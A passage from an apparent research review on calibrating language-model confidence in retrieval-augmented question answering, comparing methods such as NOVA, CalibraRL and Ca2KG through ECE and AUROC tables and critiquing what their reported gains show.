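| Wyoming → Idaho | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.380 | 1.14 |
| Wyoming → Wyoming | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.055 | 3.17 |
| Idaho → Wyoming | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.060 | 3.18 |

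Almost all of the difference comes from whether the passages support the final answer, so the result depends on the source of that judgment. The researchers tried three sources, and the table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for each, using Llama 2 with passages from Contriever.

| Source of the support scores | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.675 | 0.734 | 0.638 |
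| Changes in Llama 2's own token probabilities | 0.671 | 0.727 | 0.626 |
| An entailment classifier | 0.698 | 0.747 | 0.679 |
| MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against text | 0.759 | 0.798 | 0.725 |

The correction helped only when another model judged whether the passages supported the answer. When the support scores came from Llama 2's own token probabilities, AUROC fell slightly on all three datasets. Soudani and colleagues note that this method makes more errors than the other two in judging how the passages relate to the answer, so Llama 2 may have had useful information that the method missed. But the improvement with MiniCheck shows only that the passages contained such information, not that Llama 2 had it and failed to use it.

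The correction is also too weak to make uncertainty rise as it should when a model keeps an answer that the passages contradict. If the answer is unchanged, $E$ is 1 and the factor can't exceed 1.15. On PopQA, semantic entropy fell from 4.10 to 3.38 on average in these cases. Multiplying 3.38 by 1.15 gives 3.89, which is still below 4.10.

*NOVA* tries to teach the answering model to judge the passages itself. The training has four steps:

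1. The researchers take questions from HotpotQA, which often require facts from more than one text, and build groups of three passages. Some groups contain the right passage and at least one that contradicts it, some contain the right passage and unhelpful ones, and some contain only unhelpful ones.
2. The model writes several responses to each question. In each response, it judges whether each passage can answer the question and whether the group consistently suggests one answer. It then gives its answer and its confidence.
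3. The researchers discard responses with wrong judgments, and those whose reasoning doesn't apply their rules for conflicting and unhelpful passages. Among the rest, they choose the response whose confidence is closest to 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. They also balance the three types of group.
4. They fine-tune the model on the roughly 2,000 examples that remain.

They compared this with an ordinary prompt, a prompt containing the rules, and "label-only" training, which used the same answers and confidence values without the reasoning. The table shows results averaged over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

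| Method | ECE, main test | AUROC, main test | ECE, 5 passages | AUROC, 5 passages | ECE, Contriever | AUROC, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.662 | 0.277 | 0.669 | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Prompt with the rules | 0.350 | 0.638 | 0.229 | 0.654 | 0.399 | 0.619 |
| Label-only training | 0.406 | 0.646 | 0.261 | 0.666 | 0.507 | 0.611 |
| *NOVA* | 0.296 | 0.730 | 0.198 | 0.728 | 0.300 | 0.708 |

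The paper's main gains, 10.9 points in domain and 8.0 points out of domain, are measured against the ordinary prompt. Against label-only training, the gains are 11.0 and 6.3 points. The term "in domain" understates how much the main test differs from training, because three of its four datasets were not used in training. The out-of-domain test, which produced the 8.0-point gain, gave the model five passages instead of three.

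Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, produced about half of the ECE improvement on the main test but slightly lowered AUROC. Only the full training improved both, so its gains can't come just from lowering confidence on every answer.

It is less clear which part of the training mattered. Label-only training helped the two ordinary instruction-tuned models but made ECE worse for the two distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled models normally reason before answering, and label-only training gave them no examples of reasoning. Some of the full method's advantage may therefore come from keeping the reasoning rather than from judging passages. Training on reasoning without passage judgments would help separate these effects.

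The paper also reports an ablation, a test of the method's separate parts. The researchers grouped the test questions by which rule applied and substituted the trained model's responses in one group at a time. ECE fell each time, so the trained model was better calibrated under all three conditions. Showing that each rule was necessary would require training new models without that rule. The trained models also judged passages more accurately, by about 10 points for the instruction-tuned models and 5 for the distilled ones.

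### Lower ECE from higher accuracy or higher confidence

Ordinary instruction tuning illustrates how ECE can improve even if confidence doesn't become more informative. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on three datasets. Tuning increased confidence in all nine combinations, while accuracy often changed little. The ECE of answer probabilities got worse in all nine, but the ECE of stated confidence improved in six. These are the changes in stated confidence for Llama 3.1 8B:

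| Dataset | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82% → 82% | 49% → 90% | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71% → 76% | 47% → 91% | 0.240 → 0.159 |
| MMLU | 64% → 68% | 48% → 92% | 0.166 → 0.237 |

The base model's stated confidence averaged about 48% on every dataset, and the tuned model's averaged about 91%. Neither average varied with accuracy across the datasets. ECE improved on the two easier datasets because the model's accuracy there was closer to 91% than to 48%.

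This may also explain why *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that tuning made stated percentages less accurate. Only a quarter of the options rated in that study were right, so higher confidence moved the average percentage further from 25%.

ECE can also fall because a model gives fewer wrong answers. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer from five retrieved passages or say "I don't know". Confidence $c$ was the average probability of the answer's tokens. The reward was $1 - 0.5(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-1 - 0.5c^2$ for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9 and −1.13 at 0.5.

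The reward for a refusal depended on the model's other sampled responses to the same question. It was 0.44 if one of six answers was right and −0.44 if five were. The calculation starts with every accuracy rate equally likely, updates those probabilities using the sampled answers, and gives a positive reward if the model's accuracy on the question is probably below 50%.

The table shows results before and after training on about 10,000 examples. The share answered is calculated from the reported accuracy and the reported share of questions that the model either answered correctly or refused.

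| Model and dataset | Share answered | Accuracy when answering | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 64% → 39% | 43% → 69% | 0.318 → 0.193 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 75% → 76% | 68% → 80% | 0.147 → 0.133 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 52% → 36% | 39% → 57% | 0.433 → 0.348 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 80% → 54% | 43% → 56% | 0.444 → 0.266 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 83% → 79% | 69% → 80% | 0.239 → 0.172 |
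| Qwen, HotpotQA | 60% → 45% | 43% → 59% | 0.513 → 0.338 |

Mean ECE fell by 30.8%, but accuracy rose by more than ECE fell in four of the six rows. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen in those four cases. For Llama on Natural Questions, average confidence would have risen from about 0.75 to 0.88. The token score came closer to accuracy mainly because accuracy rose.

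Llama learned to refuse mostly where it would have been wrong, even though its token probabilities for the remaining answers stayed too high. On Natural Questions, its wrong answers fell from 36.6% to 12.1% of all questions, while its right answers fell only from 27.5% to 26.5%. Removing the confidence term from the reward lowered average accuracy by about 1 point for each model. Zhang and colleagues report ECE only for the full method, so it is unclear how much that term improved calibration.

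*When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) used no training. Its method, Ca2KG, has a model answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which actor appeared in which film. Ca2KG then prompts the model to answer twice more, once assuming that it was wrong because the retrieved facts were poor, and once assuming that it used the facts badly. Confidence depends on how many of the three answers agree, so "Idaho", "Idaho" and "Wyoming" give Idaho a confidence of 0.67.

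The paper describes a more complex causal score, which multiplies an answer's average probability across the prompts by 1 minus the variation between prompts. But the paper's instructions require the same probabilities for all three prompts, so the variation is always 0 and the score equals the share of votes.

With GPT-3.5 on the simpler questions of MetaQA, a dataset about films, ECE fell from 0.433 with ordinary retrieval to 0.067, while accuracy rose from 55% to 88%. A version without either counterfactual prompt already had 86.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.134. That ECE almost equals its error rate, as one would expect if the model gave every answer full confidence, so most of the improvement came from higher accuracy. The further fall from 0.134 to 0.067 suggests better-calibrated confidence, since accuracy hardly changed. But Ren and colleagues didn't change the retrieved facts between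 prompts, so agreement measures whether the model keeps its answer when challenged, not whether its confidence responds to different evidence.

### Tests on new wordings and new evidence

The Contriever test in *NOVA* is the best evidence that a trained improvement can carry over to new kinds of passages. The models had trained on passages that Gemini wrote, but their ECE also fell by 39% on average with passages from an actual search. Real searches also return flawed passages that don't fit the categories used in training, such as ones that are partly right or out of date. *NOVA* doesn't report results for these passages separately, and the test covers only short answers from small models.

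Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between datasets but kept the same search system. After training on TriviaQA, Llama's right answers on Natural Questions outnumbered its wrong ones by 9.7% of all questions. On HotpotQA, wrong answers slightly outnumbered right ones. These figures measure when the model chose to answer and how often it was right, not whether its confidence scores remained calibrated.

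The main results for these remedies don't include the kind of test Xia and colleagues used, which compares confidence in reworded answers with confidence in answers that mean something else. AUROC is a weaker test because a model can raise it without judging its answer. Suppose a model learned to state 90% confidence when the passages agree and 30% when they conflict. If it is right more often when they agree, its AUROC will rise, but for any given set of passages it would state the same confidence in "Idaho" and "Wyoming".

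Seo and colleagues trained models to distinguish right from wrong answers without giving them passages. *NOVA* trained models to respond to passages, but its training didn't compare their confidence in different answers to the same question. A model could therefore learn either skill without the other.
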